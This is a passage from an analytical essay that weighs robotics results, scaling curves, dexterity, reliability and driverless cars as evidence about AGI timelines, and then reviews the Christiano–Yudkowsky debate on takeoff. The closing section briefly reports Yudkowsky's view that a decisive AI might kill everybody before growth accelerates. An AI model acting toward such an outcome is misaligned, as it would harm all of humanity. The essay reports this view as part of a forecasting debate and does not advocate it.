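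The curve is smooth, but improvement is discouragingly slow. If a perfect score is 1, going from 100,000 to a million demonstrations cut the shortfall from 0.53 to 0.42, or 79% of its earlier value. At that rate, halving the remaining shortfall would take three more tenfold increases (0.79³ ≈ 0.5), to a billion demonstrations. The fit also rests on only four points. The first was at zero, where a power law cannot start, so the researchers had to use the amount of task-specific data instead.

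Other groups have found similar patterns with different kinds of data. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video of people. The error in predicting human movements fell predictably as the hours increased, and it was a good guide to how well a real robot performed. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports a comparable pattern for models that predict the results of a robot's actions, with better predictions leading to better planning. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that performance on real robots improved with more training data, using about 20,000 hours from nine robot platforms. Toyota's researchers found in simulation that performance on new tasks rose steadily as they trained on a quarter, half and then all of their institute's own tasks.

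These curves support the idea that the method behind language models also works for robots. But most of them show the effect of adding recordings of physical work, which a company building a chatbot has no reason to collect. Language models and robots can both improve smoothly without progress in one helping the other.

The curves also depend on how developers use the data. Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of their demonstrations or all of them, with and without labels for speed and quality. With the labels, the model kept improving as they added worse demonstrations, but without them it could get worse. In another test, removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks substantially hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less damage. So the number of hours is a poor measure of the value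 of a robot company's data. Precision may be especially hard to get from outside data, since *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that the quality of a system's demonstrations can limit how precisely it moves even when it handles new situations very well.

### A better general model with the same robot data

If general AI and robotics share their main problem, replacing the general model inside a robot with a smarter one should make the robot better, even with no new robot data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding the same tiny output network to nine general image and language models, with between 1.7 and 31 billion parameters, and training them all on the same robot data. They used three simulators and no physical robots.

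In the Calvin simulator, models that were better at answering questions about pictures were also better at controlling a robot. In SimplerEnv and LIBERO, the two abilities had no apparent relation. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, succeeded in 60.4% of SimplerEnv trials, and the largest, Qwen3-VL-30B, in 44.8%. Even in Calvin, a Qwen3-VL model with about 2 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 31 billion.

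Part of this is noise. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 trials, so those two results amount to 58 successes and 43. That gap is only about two standard errors, and the two models were picked from nine. The researchers also reported each model's best result from several stages of training. Data like these could easily fail to show a weak relation, but they would probably have shown a strong one.

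In another experiment, general models received extra training in answering questions about space, robots and physical tasks. One scored 60% better on such questions afterwards, but none controlled a robot better than the original model, and most did slightly worse. *Vlaser* (2025) also warns that gains in reasoning about physical tasks may not lead to better control.

Zhang and colleagues traced the problem mainly to vision. When they kept the image-processing part of a model called PaliGemma fixed during robot training, its SimplerEnv score fell from 55.25% to 13.25%. When they instead kept the part that represents words fixed, the score fell by only three points. In another model, they trained the image part to help predict real robot movements before fixing it, which raised the score from 27.6% to 45.7%. The features that help a model describe a cup apparently differ somewhat from those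 it needs to pick the cup up.

*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from larger models in tests on real robots. It compared three general models as the basis for the same robot design. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt.

The choice of general model still matters a great deal. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) changed only the starting parameters of the image and language model, keeping the movement network, the robot data and the training budget the same. Scores rose by 7.6 to 21.4 points. But the better starting parameters came from additional training designed for robots, so the gain shows how much a general model lacks before anyone adapts it. So for models of this size, general training is necessary, but more of it doesn't guarantee a better robot.

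### Unfamiliar homes and outside tests

A robot's score in its developer's laboratory is a poor predictor of how it would do elsewhere. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, giving it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects and wiping up spills. It followed far more of them than the developer's earlier models did. Across all their experiments, success was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that it is hard to establish that any of these were new, because such a large dataset may contain something similar that nobody noticed.

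Scores on public benchmarks are generally much lower. RoboChallenge tests models on standard tasks using real robots. *DM0* (2026) reports that π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded 17.67% of the time when a single version had to do all the tasks. DM0 reached 37.3% under the same rule and 62% when its developers trained a specialist version. On 11 of the tasks with one type of arm, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 33.6% for a deliberately simple model and 12.7% for π0.5. Rivals reported these scores for π0.5, and the newer π0.7 might do considerably better. Still, the gap between DM0's specialist and general versions suggests that the breadth common in language models still lowers success rates in robotics.

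Outside testing is also becoming broader. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) let evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and surroundings, then compare two models at a time. After more than 600 such comparisons of seven general-purpose robot models, they concluded that this method ranked the models more accurately than a central test with fixed tasks. Because the tasks vary, it is also harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

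### General models that control the arm themselves

In 2026 researchers began using the strongest general models to control robots directly. The model takes in camera images, reasons in words, and outputs where the gripper should go next, while ordinary software moves the joints. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes one way to make this easier. Software draws axes centred on the gripper onto the wrist camera's image, to show the model where a movement in each direction would take the gripper.

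Models that nobody had adapted to robots have done well on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time without any robot training, more often than any specially trained robot model then on the list. It almost never succeeded at tasks that needed precision. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reports that RoboDawn reached 35.67% without any training on the tasks and 47.17% after seeing one demonstration of each, compared with 19.34% for a robot model trained on the full set of demonstrations.

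RoboLab-120 is a set of simulated tasks of varying difficulty for a single robot arm (*RoboLab*, 2026). *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that a general model with well-designed supporting software succeeded 83.3% of the time on these tasks, 26.2 percentage points above the best earlier result. The same approach worked in 15 of 20 attempts at four tasks on a real robot. Twenty attempts are too few for much confidence, but they show that the approach can also work outside simulation.

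These controllers are also slow and clumsy in physical tests. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) compares nine general models on six tasks with real arms. None was precise or efficient enough to complete the tasks within a practical number of actions. Yet performance doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, an almost fivefold increase. The fastest rate of execution also rose 4.4 times, and the lowest cost fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. Four months is a short period from which to judge a trend, and scores that start near zero can double several times before a robot becomes useful.

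These findings seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that general ability predicted robot control poorly. One likely reason is that their models produced movements directly, without reasoning first. A large general model can detect that it has missed a cup and try again, which relies more on general intelligence than the first grasp does. RoboDawn's success rate without a demonstration rose from 23.7% with a limit of 60 commands to 35.7% with a limit of 240, as expected if it often recovers from mistakes.

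Combining a general model with a specially trained robot model may work better than using either alone. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra could either move the robot itself or call on a specially trained robot model. Together they matched the best specially trained models and used far fewer tokens than Astra working alone. They still did worse than if the better of the two had been chosen for every task. Astra sometimes called on the robot model at the wrong time, or disturbed the robot's grip when taking back control.

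These results are stronger evidence of transfer than RT-2 provided, because the experimenters gave the general models only one robot demonstration or none. It is harder for outsiders to check what the models' developers had included in training. Byrnes expected an AGI to pick up robot control this way, but language models are now doing a weak version of it. A forecaster can reasonably treat progress in general models as evidence that robots will improve. Treating better robots as evidence of progress toward AGI would require evidence that work on robots makes general models more capable.

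### From robots back to general reasoning

Much of the evidence on this reverse transfer concerns damage to general abilities. *World Action Agent* (2026) warns that training an image and language model to predict robot movements may weaken its general understanding and reasoning. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) made general image and text data 3.4% of its training mixture, partly to stop the model from forgetting what it knew. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) describes mixing in questions about physical scenes even during the last stage of training, for the same reason. Developers would not need these precautions if robot data reliably improved general reasoning.

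Forgetting may come from the training method rather than the data. *Robot-R1* (2025) compares two ways of learning from robot demonstrations. In ordinary supervised training, the model learns to copy the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it reasons in words about what state the robot will be in next and is rewarded for good predictions. Reinforcement learning improved performance on a range of questions about physical tasks, while supervised training often made it worse. So robot data can improve reasoning, at least about robots. This result doesn't show whether the benefit extends to programming, mathematics or running a company.

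A direct test would train two copies of a general model, using the same computing power for each. One would receive a large amount of robot data, and the other an equal amount of text, pictures and ordinary video. Researchers would then compare them on subjects unrelated to robots. The second copy is needed for comparison because any extra data might help, and because video of a falling glass may teach a model as much about gravity as data from a robot that drops one.

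A null result would not settle the question, because robot datasets are still small. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes one of the larger collections, more than 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with hand-held grippers, which is only about eleven years of continuous activity. A positive result would be more informative, especially if the advantage grew with the amount of robot data, but it would show that physical experience is useful for general intelligence, not that it is necessary. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 would be a good model for such a test, since it was trained on action data alongside images and video, and the company could train it again without the action data and compare the two versions.

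## Why physical work has lagged behind mental work

General AI models can control a robot a little, but they are much better at mathematics and programming. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility.

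Moravec explained this by evolution. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, and people are so good at both that they don't notice the effort. He thought abstract reasoning, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, seems hard mainly because humans have had little time to get good at it.

Roboticists today offer other explanations, such as too little data, poor hands and unreliability, and these have different implications for AGI. If robots lag only because they have less data to learn from, robotics is the same problem as language modeling, but with poorer inputs. If physical work also requires better hands, or a learning method that language models lack, robotics involves a problem that language modeling doesn't.

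### What robots can do unaided

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes that by the end of 2025 language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answers with a pencil. In 2026 general models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

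The best comparison for robots is a list of 15 household tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025. They include opening doors, using a key and peeling an orange, and an eight-year-old could do most of them. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence showed robots doing 10 of the 15 within three and a half months. Its robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, after up to nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks. They took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all of them, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Holson published a harder list in January 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. By September 2026, nobody seemed to have announced a solution to any of them.

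Robots in commercial use can be slow too. In May 2026, a writer for Understanding AI visited a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse where a robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. The robot's maker said that newer installations were twice as fast, but it had to retrain the robot for every new product.

Robots have improved much more at moving around, which Moravec had also thought very difficult, than at handling objects. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. Another ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record, although Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) notes that it had handlers and a course mapped in advance. Running is easier to learn than housework because the ground stays still, while a pillow, a bag of crisps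 and a glass of water all react differently when a robot picks them up. The gap in 2026 is mostly between mental work and handling objects, rather than between mental and physical work in general.

Videos of robots make this gap look smaller than it is. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. Some robots also have a hidden human operator. 1X launched Neo in October 2025 as a humanoid ready for the home, but a person was steering it from the side, according to NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask*.

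### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings.

His first figure is plausible. Developers train the largest models on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). If a token is about three quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need 57,000 years to read ten trillion tokens.

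Goldberg also says that at the current rate of collection, robots will catch up in 100,000 years. That figure shows the size of the gap well but is a bad forecast, because the rate is rising. If the total amount of data doubles every year, it will reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years, and if it grows tenfold every year, in five. The eleven years of recordings behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1 suggest that the total may be growing quickly, although people made them with hand-held grippers, not robots.

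Robots may not need as much data as language models. At a forum in July 2026, Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, guessed that about 100 million hours of data would let robots understand open-ended instructions and do common tasks out of the box, with a basic success rate of 70% to 80%. That is about 11,400 years, roughly a ninth of Goldberg's figure. Other speakers expected robots to reach this point in two to five years, according to Dong Jing's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, a report on a Chinese financial news site.

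Simulation is one possible source of the missing data. It already works well for walking, flying and backflips, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects. The result of a grasp depends on friction, tiny surface features and slight bending, which engineers cannot measure or model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can cause a robot to drop a glass of water.

Video of people is another possible source of training data for robots. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but Goldberg did not expect anyone to extract precise three-dimensional movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. Companies now record their own video with cameras worn by people at work. In May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, a startup called Shift offered to clean any New York flat for free so that it could film the work with cameras on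 the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies.

The strongest evidence that robots can learn from human video comes from Dyna Robotics, which trained a model on up to a million hours of it. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after some additional training on robots, the model's combined score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Its score for turning a lockbox key stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours, then jumped to 90% at a million. As Yudkowsky warned, a fairly steady average can hide a sudden gain in one ability.

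Those scores rose by an average of 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. If that trend continued, the combined score would reach about 86% at a billion hours, or 114,000 years, which happens to be close to Goldberg's figure. Four data points are a weak basis for this projection, but they suggest that human video may reduce the shortage but not end it soon.

The data explanation fits the pattern of successes better than Moravec's evolutionary one. Sight is hundreds of millions of years older than reasoning, yet AI became good at recognising images once developers had millions of labelled photographs. Running is also ancient, and robots can practise it extensively in simulation. Physical Intelligence also interprets Moravec's paradox as a result of scarce data. People don't write instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone can already do it and nobody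 can put it into words. When the company trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same demonstrations of Holson's tasks, without any broader robot training, the model failed every task.

If this is right, robots face the same problem as language models, but with poorer inputs. But an eight-year-old has had less than five years of waking experience and can do most of Holson's tasks, so current methods need far more data than people do. Language models also need far more text than a child reads, since their training text would take 57,000 years to read. Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm, could argue that this inefficiency is the real problem in both robotics and language.

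Results over the next few years could show which explanation is better. If robots keep improving as companies add recordings while keeping much the same networks, poor inputs were the main obstacle. If a robot learns an unfamiliar job from a few hours of its own practice, without a huge dataset, someone has probably found a better learning method. That method would probably help with mental work too.

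### Brooks on touch, and what cameras can do instead

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, thinks robot developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that training on huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already found good ways to represent them. Speech software cuts sound into short frames and separates the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image software keeps neighbouring points together and looks for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, much as the visual part of a cat's brain does. Text was already a compact record of language. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

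Brooks shows how much touch matters with an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish researcher who studies the hand. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Tesla and the robot maker Figure planned to teach their humanoids mainly from video, which doesn't record touch. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

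Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots used a key and spread peanut butter with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers, but no force sensors. Holson had chosen some of the tasks because he thought they would need force feedback or many-fingered hands. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying, "I was wrong on all those counts." In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he explains how cameras can partly replace touch. A wrist camera records the gripper's rubber fingers bending or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer the force from those images.

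This is a good reply to the claim that robots can't learn such tasks from vision, but it doesn't show that they can do them well enough to be useful. The woman with numb fingertips managed to light the match, but slowly, and Physical Intelligence's robots were also slow. The robots' slowness may have other causes, such as cautious demonstrations, but both results suggest that sight can replace touch if the task is done much more slowly.

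Good robot hands are also hard to make. Newman reports that some have as many as 27 ways to move, about as many as a human hand, and some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip. But those sensors don't survive heavy use, and no robot hand combines human levels of strength, sensitivity and reliability. For Holson's hardest laundry task, turning a shirt the right way out and hanging it up, Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

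Having a person operate the same robot by remote control can help show whether the body or the software is limiting it. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently under remote control, which showed that the body was good enough for bartending but the software was not. But in the shirt-folding test on unfamiliar arms, π0.7 failed about as often as skilled human operators. The similar failure rates suggest that the arms or the lack of touch caused some of the failures, though a more capable model might still have done better, because remote operators can't feel the cloth.

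Robots may be held back by their hands, which would be a mechanical problem and not evidence about intelligence. They may also lack touch data, which would again be a problem of poor inputs. Researchers could test this second explanation by training the same network on the same demonstrations with and without touch signals. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has built a device that could supply such data. The wearer's hand controls a robot hand mounted about ten centimetres away, and sensors on the robot hand record what it touches.

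Brooks also suspects that current systems learn the wrong thing. Most learn to choose their next action from their current sensor readings, whereas he thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. That would be a problem of method, and it might well be relevant to general intelligence. If a robot still fumbled after developers had given it good touch sensors and plenty of touch data, that would suggest he is right.

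### A hundred steps in a row

A robot that can do each part of a job may still often fail to finish it. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the job. If failures are independent, the robot finishes 37% of the time (0.99 to the power 100). At 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 99% of the time, though the difference would be hard to see by watching a single step.

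The calculation assumes that the robot can't recover from a mistake. If it notices and corrects nine failures out of ten, a robot with 99% reliability per step does as well as one with 99.9% that can't recover. Some mistakes are easy to correct, such as missing a cup and reaching again, but others, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone.

Failed attempts matter much less in mathematics and programming than in physical work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a computer can check every proof. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and nobody has to look at the failures. A programmer can also test code before anyone uses it. A robot could make 50 attempts in a simulation, if the simulation were accurate enough, but in a real kitchen it would have to clean up after each failure.

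Robots are already reliable in some narrow jobs. Yao said that AgiBot's robots had reached 99.99% reliability on a consumer electronics production line. Package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, drop a few packages an hour and rely on people to help. They have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data, or about 520 packages an hour if they sorted continuously. At that rate, dropping three packages an hour would mean a success rate of 99.4%, which is evidently good enough when a person can pick them up.

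Robots are much less reliable when their surroundings change. Holson says that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to need ten times as much data. Conventional factory arms have repeated movements precisely for decades, so the harder problem is coping with small changes, which is a problem for general models too.

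Long jobs also require a robot to remember what it has done and change its plan when something goes wrong. Understanding AI reported that Physical Intelligence's most recent model could remember up to 15 minutes by compressing earlier observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, said he was leaving long-term planning to the general AI companies and concentrating on tasks of five to ten minutes. If upgrading the general model, without adding robot data, lets robots finish much longer jobs, then making robots reliable is largely the same problem as making language models reliable. Most of the difficulty is specific to robots if each new job still needs weeks of practice.

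Physical mistakes can also hurt people, so a robot usually needs protective equipment around it. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs reports an estimate by Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey that only about $20 of every $100 spent on installing robots pays for the machine, while most of the rest pays for safety systems. These costs would slow a model's spread even if it could do a job as well as a person.

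### Driverless cars

Driving is a useful test of these explanations because it requires almost no dexterity and companies can collect driving data cheaply. The car's hardware already works well, and the software only has to steer, accelerate and brake. If touch and data were the only obstacles, driverless cars should have arrived quickly.

Self-driving cars took decades to develop. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced in 1987 that a vehicle had driven itself along a motorway near Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. Google began testing its own cars on public roads in 2009. Brooks published his essay *AGI Has Been Delayed* in May 2019. At that time Waymo, which had grown out of the Google project, was offering rides in Phoenix to only 400 approved people, and Brooks knew of no trial on public roads anywhere without a safety driver or steward on board. Uber was far from its goal of one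 human intervention every 13 miles. Even at that rate, fewer than half of ten-mile trips would have gone without an intervention if interventions came at random.

Brooks was right to doubt the most optimistic forecasts of the time. Elon Musk had said that in 2020 Tesla would have a million cars on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of that year.

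Waymo's robotaxi service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day. But its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

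The safety record was good by 2025. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company was assessing its own cars, though it used crash reports that it must file with regulators. The distance was too short to compare deaths alone, since American drivers have roughly 1.3 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, or less than one per 56.7 million.

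The long delay between the first trials of self-driving cars and a public service supports the reliability explanation. The early cars could handle most of a journey, and engineers spent the following years on the rare situations that remained. Household robots may not need as long, since a badly folded shirt harms nobody, but a humanoid that could fall on a child would have to be more reliable.

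Waymo's cars drive themselves without general intelligence. Goldberg had heard that the company combines learned models with conventional engineering, and its cars can request guidance from remote staff in unfamiliar situations. Waymo also operates only in areas it has prepared for. Like Yudkowsky's fenced-off roads, this restriction partly makes driving easier rather than improving the car's understanding. Waymo's success is therefore only modest evidence of progress towards AGI, even though its cars rely heavily on neural networks.

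### Is driving a lower bound for AGI?

In 2019 Brooks used the slow progress of driverless cars to argue that AGI was a long way off. He reasoned that a human-level AI should be able to drive, because people can and driving needs much less than full human intelligence, so AGI can't arrive before driverless cars. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project and by then ran the driverless vehicle company Aurora, had said that such cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least as long, which puts it no earlier than about 2049.

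A reader pointed out in the comments that Urmson had also predicted small driverless services within five years, and had given 30 to 50 years for the cars to spread after that. If so, Brooks had mistaken the estimated time to replace the world's cars for the estimated time to build one that drives itself. Brooks replied that the early services would work only in limited areas, and that Urmson's figure was for a car that can go anywhere a person can. Waymo still doesn't offer such a car. But the reader's interpretation fits Urmson's words better, since Urmson said the technology would "phase in" over those decades.

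The argument also depends on what AGI means. In an earlier essay, Brooks (2017) described AGI research as an attempt to build autonomous agents that operate "much like beings in the world", and such an agent should be able to drive. But under the definitions that cover only mental work, a system could be an AGI and still be unable to judge within a tenth of a second whether a cyclist is about to swerve. In that case, AGI could arrive before the first fully capable driverless car.

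Brooks could answer that a general intelligence should at least be able to learn to drive. Never having driven doesn't make a blind person less intelligent, but most sighted adults can learn in a few dozen hours. If a system with good cameras and plenty of practice still couldn't learn, we could reasonably doubt that its intelligence was general. This version of the argument is more convincing, and it applies to definitions of AGI that include physical skill, such as Byrnes's.

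Even then, AGI doesn't have to wait for car engineers to succeed. The argument shows only that AGI can't arrive before some AI can drive, and the first AI that can drive anywhere might be the AGI itself. Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years was for his own industry. If another company built an AGI in 2035 and it learned to drive the same year, that estimate would have been wrong, but Brooks's premise that an AGI can drive would still be true.

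## How each view turns into short-term predictions

Brooks's argument about driving combined a claim about what an AGI could do with an estimate of how fast an industry would deploy driverless cars. Most forecasts in this dispute also combine technology and adoption. To turn a view about technology into a date, forecasters have to estimate when engineers will be able to do something, how quickly people will then use it, and how much of that use will appear in the figures they track, such as robot sales or economic growth.

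Suppose an industry produces 10% of a country's output, wages make up 60% of its costs, and a new AI system can do half of its workers' jobs at almost no cost. If every firm adopted the system, the saving would be worth 3% of national output (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50). If only a fifth of the firms have adopted it after five years, the saving is 0.6%, or about 0.1% a year, which is too little to notice in national statistics. A much weaker system that could do only a tenth of the jobs would also save 0.6% if every firm used it. A forecaster therefore can't tell from growth figures alone whether AI is weak or just not used much.

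Slow adoption can also make the technology that is ready first show up later in the statistics. Suppose learned robot control becomes good enough for most factory work in 2029, and AI becomes able to do software research in 2030. An AI laboratory could start using its own research software the week it was ready. Factories would have to buy machines, rearrange production lines and wait for old equipment to wear out, so it might take until 2038 for half of them to have the robots.

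### The order of events on each view

The two views imply different orders of arrival for four milestones: wide use of factory robots with learned control, faster economic growth, AI that does software research without human help, and AGI.

Christiano expected useful robots early. In a discussion with colleagues, he predicted driverless cars and trucks everywhere, another halving of the number of people needed in warehouses, and perhaps a halving of human work in manufacturing, which would raise total output only modestly. He did not expect some other advances until the world economy had doubled within a four-year period, including prototype factories that build other factories in under two years and automated researchers that could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. He allowed that such advances might come at the start of that doubling, since they could cause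 it.

Even on this gradual view, the last stage is short. Christiano told Yudkowsky that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, bottlenecks included, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). "Gradual" here means that people see powerful AI at work before the last stage begins.

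Yudkowsky thought AGI could come before faster growth or any great change in factories. In his exchange with Christiano, he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the AI killed everybody. World output is the sum of a huge number of things, and each stage of production has to wait for others, so he thought a big improvement in one place would barely raise the total. He compared this with building an artificial bacterium, where having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism doesn't produce even 10% of the effect. He also expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale.

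Before then, he would not have been very surprised to see a Tesla plant turn refined metals and computer chips into cars without any workers, but he expected such a plant to have very little effect on output.

| Goal | Shared-technology view (Christiano) | Separate-branch view (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robots in wide use | Early, with a modest effect on output | Possible at any time, but little guide to AGI |
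| Faster economic growth | Before AGI, including a full doubling in four years | After AGI, if at all |
| Automated software research | During the period of faster growth | At about the same time as AGI |
| AGI | Last | Possibly first |

### Why the separate-branch view gives so few early predictions

Rohin Shah doubted that Yudkowsky and Christiano could find any bet that would be settled in time. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, which continues the same chat, he suggested that the two agreed on nearly everything up to the point when, in Yudkowsky's view, whatever drives AI's impact first appears.

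If AGI depends on a core that nobody has found, events before its discovery depend mostly on other things, such as ordinary trends in computing. Yudkowsky claimed no special knowledge of those. Asked whether chips would keep improving for three more years, he would have said yes, like anyone else. He did expect some trends to break upwards, but he couldn't tell which. In 2015 he could not have predicted that Go would be one of them, so he would have had to bet on many trends at once. Christiano was willing to make such a bet if they could agree on how to count the breaks, but they never agreed.

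Yudkowsky made one general prediction, that the time between an AI's first success at a narrow task and its overtaking the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano suggested measuring how long AI took to go from the work of an engineer paid $50,000 a year to that of one paid $500,000. But he too expected such intervals to last years, rather than the decades chess and Go had taken, so this measure didn't clearly separate their views either.

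One commenter on the transcript thought that predictions like this came from Yudkowsky's belief that technology in general moves in jumps, which supports weak ones that people can check early. His separate belief in a core of generality implies nothing about narrow AI before general AI arrives.

A lack of early predictions isn't a fault in itself. An engineer who thinks a dam will fail when the water reaches a certain height may have no unusual predictions for the years before that. Yudkowsky's view also rules out some events. He said that if Tesla were gearing up to build a factory that could copy itself, including its mines, chips and solar panels, the world would clearly fit Christiano's view rather than his own. He regretted that this test could only prove Christiano right.

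Early evidence can quickly count strongly against Yudkowsky's view, but can support it only slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-driven economic boom has a 5% chance of starting in any given year if Christiano is right, and a 0.5% chance if Yudkowsky is. A boom would then multiply the odds in Christiano's favour by ten, while a year without one would multiply the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who began at even odds would be 91% confident in Christiano's view after a boom, but only 61% confident in Yudkowsky's after ten years without one.

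Cotra objected more persuasively that Yudkowsky seemed to expect powerful AI sooner than she and Christiano did, so he should disagree with them about something before 2030. He replied that he found it hard to name specific events long before the end on which he would disagree with good forecasters. Someone can believe that a core is missing without knowing when anyone will find it, but that belief alone gives no reason to expect AGI soon. Anyone who does expect it soon is making a claim about the next few years and should be able to say what would count against it.

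### Whether regulation blocks the gains

Adoption could make either view look right for the wrong reason. For example, growth might stay flat because bureaucracy slows adoption, as Yudkowsky expects, and this could be mistaken for evidence that he is right about AI.

He argued that the economy had come to reject small amounts of cleverness and reward only enough to get around the authorities. His main example was a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations. He also cited vaccines, which take a day to design but years to get approved for sale, and houses, which are already illegal to build in many places and would still be illegal if an AI built them. He pointed out that governments could greatly raise output without new technology by opening borders and allowing construction, but choose not to.

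Christiano answered that people could still build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Cotra added shipping and research on software and hardware. Google was already using machine learning to share work among its chips, a use that customers never see and regulators don't control. Yudkowsky accepted the example but thought such savings soon reach a limit. When he said he mostly expected that AIs would not be allowed to weld, Christiano objected that machines already did virtually all welding. That was an exaggeration, but regulators have not kept robots out of welding.

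Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest reply, going through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars and finance over a trillion. Restaurants, groceries and hotels together were worth about a trillion, software nearly half a trillion, and warehousing and driving hundreds of billions each. He thought existing law allowed large-scale automation in all of these sectors, and that a company that disliked one country's rules could build its new factory in another. Even in medicine and law, he argued, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice to many more clients. He thought that AI able to do all this would more than double output, even if some sectors held the rest back.

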